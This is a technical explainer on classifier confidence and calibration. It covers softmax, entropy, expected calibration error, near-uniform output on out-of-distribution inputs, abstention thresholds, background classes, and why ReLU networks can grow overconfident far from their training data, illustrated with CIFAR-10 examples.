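# How confident a model should be on familiar and unfamiliar inputs, and why it should be near-random on unfamiliar ones

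## Confidence, calibration and unfamiliar inputs

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed list of categories, called classes. Most modern classifiers are neural networks. Developers give the network many examples labelled with the correct class, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers until its answers mostly match the labels. The network then returns a probability for each class when given a new input. People use the largest probability to decide whether to act on the answer, pass the input to a human or discard it.

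Classifiers have difficulty with inputs that belong to none of their classes. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a food classifier that receives selfies from its users. The network can only divide its probability among foods. Most classifiers rely on what the paper calls the closed-world assumption, that the inputs a model meets in use come from the same distribution as its training data. Nobody can guarantee this when the public can upload images.

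The running example is a classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes: aeroplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. K stands for the number of classes, so here K = 10.

### From scores to probabilities

The last layer of the network produces ten raw scores, one per class, known as logits. A logit can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each one and dividing by the total:

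$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

If the logits for a photograph are 4 for dog, 3 for cat and 0 for each of the other eight classes, softmax gives dog a probability of 0.66, cat 0.24 and each remaining class about 0.01. Raising the dog logit from 4 to 6 increases the probability of dog to 0.93, because the exponential grows quickly.

The division makes the ten probabilities sum to one, but it also discards the overall level of the logits, because the probabilities depend only on the differences between them. Subtracting 4 from every logit in the example, which gives dog 0, cat −1 and the rest −4, leaves the probabilities unchanged. A picture on which all ten classes score badly can therefore produce the same output as one on which they all score well. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) describes softmax probabilities as normalised relative scores among the known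 classes, which need not measure whether the input belongs to any of them. The network has no eleventh output for "none of these", so any probability taken from one class has to go to another.

Confidence, in the sense used from here on, is the largest of the K probabilities. It has a floor. Ten numbers that sum to one have an average of 0.1, so the largest of them cannot be smaller than 0.1, and it equals 0.1 only when all ten are equal. In general the floor is 1/K. A two-class model can never report less than 0.5, which makes raw confidences hard to compare across models. *Performance Measurement for Deep Bayesian Neural Network* (2019) offers a simple correction, which moves the floor to 0 and leaves the top at 1:

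$$\text{rescaled confidence} = \frac{p - 1/K}{1 - 1/K}$$

When confidence is rescaled so that chance is 0 and certainty is 1, a confidence of 0.60 becomes 0.20 for a two-class model, where chance is 0.50, and 0.56 for a ten-class model, where chance is 0.10.

*LiNiO2/NiO Phase Prediction Using Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) applies the same rescaling to compare networks with different numbers of classes, but overstates its effect by presenting zero as the confidence that a network now assigns to an image it cannot fit to any class. Rescaling sets where zero lies on the scale, but doesn't make a network produce equal probabilities for such an image. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, found that networks seldom do so. They attributed this to the fast-growing exponential in softmax, which turns small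 differences between logits into large differences between probabilities. When they fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its average confidence was 91%, or 0.90 after rescaling.

Confidence also leaves out everything below the top probability. *Useful Confidence Measures* (2022) contrasts inputs that share a top probability but differ in the rest. In one case the model gives dog 0.5 and cat 0.5. In another it gives dog 0.5 and spreads the remaining half evenly over the other nine classes. Entropy separates the two cases. It measures how widely a distribution spreads:

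$$H(p) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \ln p_k$$

Entropy is 0 when one class has all the probability and highest, at ln K, when each of the K classes has 1/K. For ten classes the maximum is about 2.30. The even split between dog and cat has an entropy of 0.69, while the version with nine weak alternatives has 1.79. *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data* (2026) converts entropy to a score from 0 to 1 by dividing it by its maximum and subtracting the result from 1, which gives 0.70 for the first case and 0.22 for the second.

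The choice between the two measures may matter less for telling familiar from unfamiliar inputs than this example suggests. Hendrycks and Gimpel also tried measuring how far the output is from the uniform distribution (1/K for every class). This distance is closely related to entropy, and its results correlated highly with those from plain confidence.

Cross-entropy is the quantity that training usually minimises. It compares the network's probabilities *p* with a target distribution *q*:

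$$L(q, p) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} q_k \ln p_k$$

An ordinary label puts the whole target on one class, so the sum reduces to minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigned to the right class. This makes the loss large when the network is confident and wrong. In the first example above, the loss is 0.42 if the photograph shows a dog, 1.42 if it shows a cat and 4.42 if it shows a frog.

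*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) cites the standard result that average cross-entropy is lowest exactly when the model's probabilities equal the true probabilities of the classes given the input. The average is over inputs from the training distribution. CIFAR-10's training distribution doesn't include photographs of apples, so training on it doesn't directly constrain the ten numbers that the network returns for one. Zhao proves more generally that two problems can agree on every training example but have opposite correct answers where the training distribution has no probability, so no method that learns from those examples alone can guarantee a low error on both.

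### Calibration

A model is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. Guo and colleagues define perfect calibration to mean that, among all predictions made with confidence *p*, a share *p* are correct. For example, out of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, 80 should be right. Calibration can therefore only be judged over many predictions.

Take 100 photographs to which the ten-class model assigns a confidence of 0.8, and suppose that it gets 70 of them right. The gap is 0.80 − 0.70 = 0.10, and the model is overconfident on this group. Expected calibration error, or ECE, extends the calculation to a whole test set. The evaluator sorts the predictions into M bins by confidence, finds the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps with weights proportional to the number of predictions in the bin:

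$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\left|\text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m\right|$$

If the test set contains only those 100 photographs, the ECE is 0.10. If we add 300 photographs at confidence 0.95 and the model gets 285 of them right, the new bin has no gap. The ECE falls to 0.025, though the gap in the first bin is still 0.10.

ECE has other weaknesses. Overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel within a bin, and the measure covers only the top probability. *Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) reviews its shortcomings and several stricter notions of calibration, and observes that ECE is still widely used, perhaps because it is easy and good enough for most purposes.

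A low ECE does not make a model useful, either. Suppose a model gives each of ten classes a probability of 0.1 on every photograph and always answers "dog". On a test set with equal numbers of each class, it is right 10% of the time with 10% confidence, so it is perfectly calibrated even though its answers are useless. On familiar inputs, a model should be both accurate and well calibrated.

Real networks tend to be overconfident instead. Guo and colleagues compared a small five-layer network from the 1990s with a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, the hundred-class counterpart of CIFAR-10. The small network's average confidence was close to its accuracy. The large network was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy. They traced part of the problem to the cross-entropy loss. A network that already classifies nearly all of its training images correctly can still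 lower this loss by raising its confidence.

All of this concerns familiar data. Guo and colleagues assume that the training, validation and test sets come from one distribution, and Yang and colleagues describe calibration as concerning the likelihood of being correct on such data only. A good calibration score on the CIFAR-10 test set is therefore no evidence that the model is well calibrated on apples. The definition is also hard to apply to apples. Every answer the model can give for an apple is wrong, so its accuracy on apples is zero, but its confidence cannot fall below 0.1, which means there will always be a gap between the two.

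### Familiar and unfamiliar inputs

An in-distribution (ID) input comes from the same source as the training data, and an out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different one. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey, defines test data as in-distribution when the joint distribution of inputs and labels, P(X, Y), is the same at test time as in training. Strictly, the terms describe sources, so a single photograph is familiar or unfamiliar only because of where it came from.

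Two data sources can differ through covariate shift or semantic shift. Under covariate shift, the inputs look different but still belong to known classes. Formally, P(X) changes while P(Y | X), the rule that connects inputs to labels, stays the same. For example, a cartoon of a dog differs in style from the photographs used to train a CIFAR-10 classifier, but "dog" is still the right answer. Under semantic shift, the input belongs to a class the model never learned. A photograph of an apple may have the same size, lighting and background as the training photographs, but "apple" is not one of the CIFAR-10 classes.

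*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats new categories and changes in the appearance of familiar ones as independent axes. In its examples, a vision system that encounters a bicycle for the first time needs to flag an unknown concept, while the same system at night sees familiar categories but may be less accurate. Both kinds of change can also occur at once. In *Exploring Covariate and Concept Shift for Detection and Confidence Calibration*, Tian, Shen and colleagues (2021) give the example of SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers that differs from CIFAR-10 in both style and classes.

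Researchers also sort unfamiliar inputs by how closely they resemble the training data. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for detecting unfamiliar inputs, counts CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet as near OOD for a CIFAR-10 model because their images also show specific objects, such as bottles and apples. It counts handwritten digits, house numbers, surface textures and scenes as far OOD because they differ from the training images in both meaning and low-level statistics. The first version, *OpenOOD* (2022), defined near sets as those with only semantic shift and far sets as those that also have obvious covariate shift.

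| Image shown to the ten-class model | Resembles the training photographs? | Right answer on the list? | Kind of input |
|---|---|---|---|
| New photograph of a dog from the CIFAR-10 test set | Yes | Yes | In-distribution |
| Cartoon of a dog | No | Yes | Covariate shift |
| Photograph of an apple | Yes | No | Semantic shift, near OOD |
| Photograph of a house number | No | No | Both shifts, far OOD |

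The boundaries are less clear than they appear in the table. Zhang and colleagues had to remove 1,203 images from Tiny ImageNet because they overlapped with CIFAR, and another 1,305 from the collection of scenes. ImageNet's thousand classes cover so much of the visual world that meaning alone no longer separates near from far, so for ImageNet they grouped the test sets by how difficult they were for existing detectors.

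Researchers disagree on whether covariate shift counts as OOD. It does under the formal definition, which the rest of this report uses. Zhang and colleagues instead classify covariate-shifted images as in-distribution, because their labels are still on the model's list. Yang and colleagues note that most research on OOD detection focuses on semantic shift, because developers usually want a model to handle changes of style. They mention medical imaging as an exception, where a model may have to be cautious and reject any input that differs from its training data.

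### Ambiguous and unfamiliar are different things

A model can be right to be unsure about a familiar input. Suppose a photograph shows either a cat or a dog, too blurred to tell which, and the training set contains many similar photographs. This is label ambiguity, or uncertainty about which known class fits. A good classifier gives cat and dog a probability of about 0.5 each and every other class almost nothing. These probabilities can be calibrated, since about half of such animals will turn out to be cats.

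When a model with only two classes, cat and dog, is given a picture of an aeroplane, neither answer is right, and a sharper picture would not help. If the model returns 0.5 for each class, its output is identical to the output for the blurred animal, so we can't tell from the output whether both answers are plausible or neither is.

A model with ten classes could distinguish an ambiguous input from an unfamiliar one, provided that it gave every class equal probability when an input fit none of them. The blurred animal would still get 0.5 for cat and 0.5 for dog, with an entropy of 0.69, while an unfamiliar input would get 0.1 for every class, with an entropy of 2.30. Softmax does not make the model spread its probability this way, and neither does ordinary training, which never includes inputs from outside the ten classes, such as an apple.

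## Deciding what the model should output on each kind of input

A classifier in use receives familiar and unfamiliar inputs mixed together, usually with nothing to tell them apart. Suppose the ten-class model receives 900 photographs from the CIFAR-10 test set and 100 photographs of apples, and reports a confidence of 0.95 on all of them. It gets 855 of the familiar photographs right, or 95%, so an evaluator who tests it only on those will find it perfectly calibrated. Over all 1,000 photographs, it is right only 85.5% of the time, and its ECE is 0.095.

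The model's confidence on the familiar photographs needs no correction. Every answer on an apple is wrong, so confidence on apples should be 0.1, the lowest value possible with ten classes. Setting confidence to 0.1 on the apples and keeping it at 0.95 on the other photographs lowers the ECE of the stream to 0.01. Confidence is 0.1 only when all ten probabilities are equal, so the model should output the uniform distribution for a class it never learned, as if it were guessing at random.

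Even this target overstates the model's chance of being right, which is zero when the input belongs to none of its classes. The error is tiny for a model with 1,000 classes, which assigns each a probability of 0.1%, but serious for a model with only two. For example, a cat-or-dog model shown a picture of an aeroplane would assign a probability of 50% to each wrong answer.

Calibration error is also a weak basis for a target, since a model that ignores its input can still be perfectly calibrated. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020) therefore prefer strictly proper scoring rules in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*. These are losses whose average is lowest only at the true probabilities. Two examples are cross-entropy against the right label (log loss) and the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the output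 and the label.

### The worst case

Suppose an input does belong to one of the ten classes, but the model has learned nothing that helps tell which. The uniform output has a log loss of 2.30 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) whichever label is right. A model that puts 0.99 on dog and spreads the remaining 0.01 evenly over the other nine classes has a loss of 0.01 if the answer is dog and 6.80 if it is anything else.

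The uniform output has the lowest worst-case loss. With ten classes, the smallest probability is at most 0.1, so the loss is at least 2.30 if that class is the right label. Any other output gives some class less than 0.1, which makes its worst-case loss higher. Liu and colleagues prove the same result for a wide family of scoring rules that includes the Brier score. Under the Brier score, the uniform output scores 0.90 whichever label is right, while the output with 0.99 on dog scores 1.98 when the answer is not dog.

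Guarding against the worst case can raise the average loss when the model has some information about the input. The confident output has a lower average loss than the uniform one if "dog" is right more than about 66% of the time. The argument for uniform output applies when nobody can reliably estimate how often the model's answer is right.

The worst-case argument also assumes that one of the ten labels is right. An apple has no right label, so its log loss is undefined. Liu and colleagues' main example is a weather chatbot whose users may type requests on any topic. They acknowledge that such requests usually have no meaningful connection to the chatbot's known categories, but their mathematical argument still assumes that every request has a true distribution over those categories. The worst-case argument is sound for inputs that have a right answer the model can't find, but the case for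 uniform output on inputs with no right answer rests on calibration.

### Inputs that might be familiar or unfamiliar

A model seldom has conclusive evidence that an input is unfamiliar, so it needs a rule for the cases in between. One such rule comes out of a training method. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Training Confidence-Calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*, proposed a "confidence loss" with two terms. One is the usual cross-entropy on labelled familiar inputs. The other is a penalty on sample unfamiliar inputs, or outliers, that grows as the output moves away from uniform. Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, worked out which output minimises this loss. They write it as

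$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}\left[-\ln p_y(x)\right] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{out}}\left[-\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{K}\ln p_k(x)\right]$$

where *y* is the right label, *p* is the network's output and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Lee and colleagues measure the penalty with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. That differs from the expression here only by a constant, so the minimum is the same.

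The derivation begins with the probability that a given input *x* is familiar. Let p(in) and p(out) be the shares of familiar and unfamiliar inputs in the stream, and let λ equal p(out)/p(in). Bayes' rule then gives

$$p(\text{in}\mid x) = \frac{p(x\mid \text{in})\,p(\text{in})}{p(x\mid \text{in})\,p(\text{in}) + p(x\mid \text{out})\,p(\text{out})}$$

The next step is to collect every part of the loss that depends on the output at this one input. If *x* is familiar, its label is *k* with probability p(k | x, in). If it is an outlier, the target is 1/K for each class. Apart from a factor that the output can't change, the loss at *x* is

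$$-\,p(\text{in}\mid x)\sum_{k} p(k\mid x,\text{in})\ln p_k \;-\; \bigl(1-p(\text{in}\mid x)\bigr)\sum_{k}\frac{1}{K}\ln p_k$$

Both sums run over the same logarithms, so they merge into one:

$$-\sum_{k} s_k \ln p_k, \qquad s_k = p(\text{in}\mid x)\,p(k\mid x,\text{in}) + \frac{1-p(\text{in}\mid x)}{K}$$

The numbers *s* are non-negative and sum to one, so this is an ordinary cross-entropy with *s* as its target, and cross-entropy is lowest when the output equals the target. A network flexible enough to set its output separately at each input would therefore return

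$$p(y\mid x) = p(\text{in}\mid x)\,p(y\mid x,\text{in}) + \frac{1-p(\text{in}\mid x)}{K}$$

The best output is a weighted average of the ordinary prediction and the uniform distribution, where the weight on the ordinary prediction is the probability that the input is familiar. Bitterwolf and colleagues prove this with Lagrange multipliers in their Theorem 2.

In this example, there are ten classes, and the input has a 0.9 probability of being a dog if it is familiar. In the right-hand column of the table, we assume that unfamiliar inputs belong to none of the ten classes, so an answer can be right only if the input is familiar.

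| Probability that the input is familiar | Confidence | Actual chance that "dog" is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.045 |
| 0 | 0.10 | 0 |

The confidence is exact when the input is certain to be familiar. Otherwise it is too high by (1 − p(in | x))/K, which is at most 1/K.

These figures depend on how common the developer assumes unfamiliar inputs to be. For an input that is equally typical of both sources, setting λ = 1, as Bitterwolf and colleagues do in their experiments, gives a 0.5 probability that the input is familiar and a confidence of 0.50. If only one input in ten is really unfamiliar, that probability should be 0.9 and the confidence 0.82.

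The theorem shows what the training objective yields, but it does not justify the uniform target, because the objective already contains it. If the developers had taught the network to call every outlier a truck, the same algebra would give a weighted average of the ordinary prediction and "truck". Liu and colleagues reach the same formula without putting a uniform target into the loss. They look for the output with the smallest worst-case loss when they know a model's predictions on familiar inputs and the probability that an input is familiar, but nothing about the labels of unfamiliar inputs. The uniform term follows from their derivation, which still assumes that every input has a true distribution over the known classes.

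Both results also describe an ideal, and Bitterwolf and colleagues warn that real training can approach the optimum infinitely slowly. The probability that an input is familiar is hard to estimate because it requires some measure of how far the input lies from the training data. According to Liu and colleagues, an ordinary network instead bases its confidence on the input's distance from the boundaries between classes. A picture of an apple can lie far from both the training photographs and every boundary, so the network can be confident about it even though it is unfamiliar. A longer version of their work, *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022), treats both distances as equally important. In the formula, p(y | x, in) depends on the boundaries between known classes, and p(in | x) depends on closeness to the training data.

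### Uniform output or the class shares

An alternative to uniform output is the best prediction a model could make without seeing the input. If 90% of the training photographs for a cat-or-dog model show dogs, that prediction is 0.9 for dog and 0.1 for cat. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) call the constant prediction with the lowest average training loss the "optimal constant solution". For cross-entropy loss, it equals the share of each class in the training labels, also known as the class marginal.

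The two targets are the same for CIFAR-10, because every class has the same number of images. For the cat-or-dog model, one target is a confidence of 0.9 and the other is 0.5.

When a photograph of a cat or a dog is so badly damaged that nobody can tell which it shows, the class shares are a better output than uniform probabilities if dogs are still 90% of such photographs. The average log loss is then 0.33 for the class shares and 0.69 for uniform output. If 90% of the photographs show cats instead, the loss for the class shares rises to 2.08, while uniform output stays at 0.69. The class shares have the lower loss only when dogs make up more than about 73% of the damaged photographs, so choosing them assumes that label frequencies stay roughly as they were in training.

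No label the model can give an aeroplane is correct. It would report 0.9 for dog and be wrong every time, with at least as much confidence as on a fairly clear photograph of a dog.

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Out-of-distribution Data through In-distribution Class Prior*, argue that a model should output each known class's share of the training data even when the input belongs to a new class. They assume that the appearance of an unfamiliar input is statistically independent of the known labels. Seeing the input therefore changes nothing, and the probability of each known class stays at its share. The theorem is correct, but it follows almost entirely from the assumption. The assumption is also odd here, because by their own definition an unfamiliar input has a label outside the known set. The probability that such an input belongs to any known class is zero, and neither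 the class shares nor the uniform distribution can express that.

Experiments by Jiang and colleagues give more limited support for using the class shares. They trained a network on a heavily imbalanced selection of ImageNet photographs and tested several detectors, which are methods for separating familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. One detector, GradNorm, uses the uniform distribution as its reference for unfamiliar inputs. When they replaced that reference with the class shares, GradNorm's average AUROC (the chance that a random familiar input gets a higher familiarity score than a random unfamiliar one) rose from 71.3% to 76.1%. A similar correction to plain confidence raised its average AUROC only from 60.0% to 60.7%.

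The class shares can therefore be a better reference point for reading the output of a network already trained on imbalanced data, but 0.9 is still not a sensible confidence for an aeroplane. Uniform output remains the safer target where new classes are likely, though some training methods adapt the target instead of fixing it at 1/K.

### When to answer and when to abstain

The choice of target matters most when somebody acts on the confidence. Kang and colleagues use a simple scheme in which a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 4 and abstaining earns 0. If the chance of being right is *c*, the expected reward for answering is

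$$c \times 1 + (1-c)\times(-4) = 5c - 4$$

This is positive only when *c* is above 0.8. In general, if a right answer adds G to the score and a wrong one subtracts L, answering raises the expected score when *c* exceeds L/(G + L).

In the earlier stream of 900 familiar photographs and 100 apples, a model with a confidence of 0.95 on everything answers every time. It earns 855 points for its right answers and loses 580 for the 145 wrong ones, which leaves 275. If its confidence on apples falls to 0.1, it abstains on all of them and ends with 675. A confidence of 0.1 still overstates its chance of being right on an apple, which is 0, but this doesn't affect the score because both numbers are far below the 0.8 threshold for answering.

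The overstatement matters when the penalty for mistakes is small. If a wrong answer loses only half a point, answering raises the expected score whenever confidence is above 0.33. A two-class model's confidence in its top class is never below 0.5, so it labels every aeroplane a cat or a dog and loses half a point each time. With K classes, uniform output leads to abstention only if the threshold is above 1/K. For two classes, a wrong answer must therefore lose more points than a right one gains.

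The same scheme can compare uniform output with the class shares. With the original rewards, the model that falls back on 0.9 for dog will answer "dog" on every unfamiliar input. It gains an average of 0.5 points on each damaged photograph, if the proportions hold, and loses 4 on each aeroplane. The model that falls back on 0.5 abstains and scores zero on both. It does better when more than one in nine unfamiliar inputs belongs to a new class.

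Developers can also build the rewards into training. Kang and colleagues trained networks to predict the reward for each class and for abstaining, instead of class probabilities. With ten equally common classes, the best prediction without seeing the input is −3.5 for every class and 0 for abstaining, so a model that falls back on it will abstain. If 90% of the examples are dogs, the best blind prediction for "dog" is +0.5, so the model will answer "dog" instead. The method is therefore cautious only if abstaining is the best blind choice given the class shares and the rewards. Experiments are needed to show whether networks actually fall back on such a prediction.

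### Inputs that look different but have a right answer

Kang and colleagues work with covariate shift, where the right answer is still one of the labels the model can choose. The model can be right about a cartoon of a dog, and near-random output would discard such correct answers. Its confidence should therefore match how often it is right about cartoons of that kind.

Suppose the ten-class model sees 100 cartoons of animals and vehicles from its list. It classifies 57 of the 60 realistic cartoons correctly, but only 12 of the 40 more abstract ones. If its confidence tracks its accuracy, it has confidence of about 0.95 on the realistic group and 0.30 on the abstract one. With rewards of +1 for a right answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, it answers the 60, abstains on the 40 and scores 45 points. A model with near-random output on all the cartoons would always abstain and score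 0, while one with high confidence on all of them would always answer and score −55.

Tian and colleagues observe that calibration research has concentrated on covariate shift and detection research on semantic shift. They say both are motivated by the idea that confidence should be low when the distribution shifts. Under covariate shift, however, confidence should fall only as far as accuracy does, so a model that is as accurate on cartoons as on photographs should be equally confident on both. If the cartoons become so abstract that the model is right only one time in ten, its calibrated confidence is 0.1, and calibration alone justifies near-random output.

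Applying the worst-case argument to every shifted input leads to the opposite mistake. *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views* (2017) describes a classifier that minimises the worst-case log loss under covariate shift. Before converting the class scores to probabilities, it multiplies each one by the input's density in the training data divided by its density in the test data. With the logits from the earlier example (4 for dog, 3 for cat and 0 for the rest), dog gets a probability of 0.66 when this ratio is 1, 0.37 when it is one half, and 0.14 when it is one tenth.

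The adjustment depends only on how rare the input was in training, so a cartoon gets a near-uniform output even if the model recognises it easily. Photographs have thousands of dimensions, and the paper warns that for inputs with many dimensions the guarantee can be too conservative and can lead to uninformative uniform predictions. A developer who has some labelled cartoons can measure accuracy on them directly instead of assuming the worst.

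### An explicit "none of these" answer

Many of the difficulties with uniform output arise because the classifier has no correct answer for an apple, but developers can add one. Bitterwolf and colleagues analyse classifiers with an extra output, often called a background class, that learns to recognise the training outliers. Its ideal probability is 1 − p(in | x), and each ordinary class *k* gets p(in | x) p(k | x, in). For the input that is familiar with probability 0.5 and, if familiar, a dog with probability 0.9, the output is 0.45 for dog, 0.05 for the other nine classes together and 0.5 for "none of these".

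The 0.45 is exactly the chance that "dog" is right, whereas the ten-class formula gave 0.50. A two-class model with the extra output can lower the probabilities of both ordinary classes to zero, so it no longer has to give each one a probability of one half when the input is an aeroplane. Calibration is also easier to define, since "none of these" is a right answer for an unfamiliar input. Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz (2023) therefore measure calibration over familiar and unfamiliar inputs together in *Unified uncertainty calibration*.

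The extra "none of these" output can also separate inputs that a uniform target merges. Bitterwolf and colleagues give the example of a program that sorts photographs of one-euro coins by the country that issued them. One side of the coin has a national design and the other is the same everywhere, so when the photograph shows the common side, the correct output is 1/K for each of the K countries. If the developers use poker chips as outliers with a uniform target, the correct output for a chip is the same, and nothing in it distinguishes a coin from a chip. A "none of these" output is close to 0 for the coin and close to 1 for the chip. A ten-class model can tell a blurred cat or dog from an unfamiliar apple without this extra output, because the blurred animal is ambiguous between only two of the classes. The coin example doesn't show how often real models confuse ambiguity with unfamiliarity,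 which has to be measured.

Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz add a "none of these" answer without using outliers. They use a separate score to measure how unusual each familiar validation input is, and relabel the 5% with the highest scores as "none of these". They then fit a function that turns the score into an extra logit, and apply softmax to all the logits together. With two ordinary classes, an ambiguous input might get probabilities of 0.4, 0.6 and 0, and an unfamiliar one 0.1, 0 and 0.9, where the last number is the probability of "none of these".

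They prefer this to the common practice of rejecting every input whose score passes a threshold. A threshold accepts or rejects with total confidence, and it can reject an unusual picture that the classifier would have easily labelled. Their own method could similarly give the extra answer to a strange but recognisable cartoon. The relabelled inputs belong to known classes, so the model learns to use the extra answer for unusual inputs more than for new classes.

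For detection alone, training toward uniform output and adding a background ("none of these") class work about equally well. Bitterwolf and colleagues compared them across five training set-ups, measuring the share of unfamiliar inputs that a detector accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of familiar ones. The average was 60.8% for an ordinary classifier and 19.5% for one trained toward uniform output. With a background class, it was 19.3% when the detector used that class's probability and 19.6% when it used the largest probability among the ordinary classes.

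The methods differ on near OOD inputs in a way the averages don't show. For a CIFAR-10 model tested on CIFAR-100, a detector that relied on the "none of these" probability accepted 72% of the unfamiliar images. The figure was 55% with the largest ordinary probability and 54% for the model trained toward uniform output. The "none of these" class was trained on a particular collection of outliers, and its probability alone was a poor guide to unfamiliar images that resembled the familiar ones. Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend the largest ordinary probability as the safest choice when developers don't know what inputs the model will receive.

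An extra answer is better if developers can add one, particularly for models with few classes or with inputs that could belong to any class. If the list of answers can't change, uniform output is the best substitute. The table shows the ten-class model's expected behaviour under both formats and the action that follows from rewards of +1, −4 and 0.

| Input | Output over the ten classes | Confidence | "None of these", if available | Action |
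|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear photograph of a dog | Nearly all on dog | Equal to accuracy on such photographs, for example 0.95 | Near 0 | Answer |
| Photograph too blurred to tell cat from dog | About 0.5 each for cat and dog | About 0.5 | Near 0 | Abstain, or ask for a sharper photograph |
| Cartoon of a dog | Mostly on dog if the model recognises such cartoons, more spread out if it doesn't | Equal to accuracy on such cartoons | Near 0 | Answer if confidence is above 0.8 |
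| Photograph of an apple | About 0.1 for every class | About 0.1 | Near 1 | Abstain |

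## Checking what an ordinary network does on unfamiliar inputs

Developers can check what an ordinary network does on unfamiliar inputs by giving it several sets of unfamiliar images and plotting its confidence. Two well-known results lead to opposite expectations for that plot. A proof shows that confidence can approach 1 as an input moves away from the training data, while in a series of experiments the output usually became less confident.

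### Running the check

The check needs four sets of images:

- **Familiar test photographs.** These show how confident the network normally is.
- **Noise.** Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, made half of their noise by shuffling the pixels of training images and half by drawing every pixel at random. They then blurred the images and restored the contrast.
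- **Corrupted photographs.** These are familiar test photographs with increasing amounts of blur, fog, noise or compression. ImageNet-C, a standard collection, has five levels of severity for each corruption.
- **New classes.** For a CIFAR-10 model, these could be CIFAR-100 and photographs of house numbers.

The developer records the confidence on every image and plots the average for each set against the set's distance from the training data, with a line at 1/K for comparison. Corrupted photographs still have a right answer, so the developer plots their accuracy too.

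Severity can serve as the distance for a single corruption, but comparing different kinds of test sets requires a common scale. Kang and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell training images from test images, using features from a separate, already trained network. Their OOD score is the average probability of "test set" that this classifier gives the test images. A score of 0.5 means it can't tell the two sets apart, and a score of 1 means it always can. The score can mislead, because a set can be easy to recognise without being hard to classify. For example, a test set containing only brown dogs would get a high score even if the network had trained on thousands of them.

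Hein and colleagues measured an ordinary CIFAR-10 network's confidence on several such sets. The last column of the table uses a confidence threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images.

| Images | Average confidence | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test photographs | 0.95 | 95% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.76 | 72% |
| ImageNet, without classes similar to CIFAR-10 | 0.76 | 70% |
| Classrooms | 0.74 | 67% |
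| House numbers | 0.80 | 78% |
| Blurred noise | 0.83 | 82% |
| Noise adjusted to raise confidence | 1.00 | 100% |

Average confidence was lower on most of the unfamiliar sets than on the familiar photographs, but still far above 0.1. The network was more confident on noise than on CIFAR-100, even though CIFAR-100 images look much more like the training photographs. For the last row, Hein and colleagues searched for small changes to each noise image that would raise the network's confidence. The altered images still looked like noise.

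The check needs more than one kind of noise. Hendrycks and Gimpel found that their digit classifier's average confidence was 91% on noise drawn from a normal distribution and 83% on noise drawn uniformly. Hein and colleagues tested a different digit network on blurred noise and found an average confidence of 46%.

Hendrycks and Gimpel had already shown in 2016 that confidence could be far too high on unfamiliar inputs and still help to detect them. Their CIFAR-10 network had an average confidence of 72% on photographs of scenes and 77% on noise, but its confidence still separated these images from familiar photographs with an AUROC of 95% for scenes and 97% for noise. Detection was much harder when the unfamiliar inputs resembled the training data. A part-of-speech tagger trained on newspaper text had an average confidence of 93% on words from blogs, and using its confidence to detect them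 gave an AUROC of only 61%.

### Why confidence can rise with distance

Hein and colleagues study networks of rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. As long as the same units stay positive, the network is a linear function of its input plus a constant. A network has a finite number of units, so it divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, each with its own function of this kind.

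Multiplying all the pixel values of any image by a growing number *a* moves the input along a straight ray away from the origin. The regions are convex, so a straight line can't leave one and come back to it, and the ray therefore changes region only a finite number of times. After the last change, every logit is a straight-line function of *a*. The class whose logit has the largest slope eventually has the highest logit, and its margin over the others grows without limit.

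Suppose that a two-class network has logits of 0.3*a* and 0.1*a* in that last region. The confidence in the first class is

$$\frac{e^{0.3a}}{e^{0.3a}+e^{0.1a}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-0.2a}}$$

| *a* | Logits | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 and 0.1 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 3 and 1 | 0.88 |
| 50 | 15 and 5 | 0.99995 |

The network has no more information about the input in the last row than in the first. Constants in the logits only delay high confidence. If the second logit were 0.1*a* + 1, the second class would lead until *a* = 5, but the first would still have a confidence of 0.9999 at *a* = 50.

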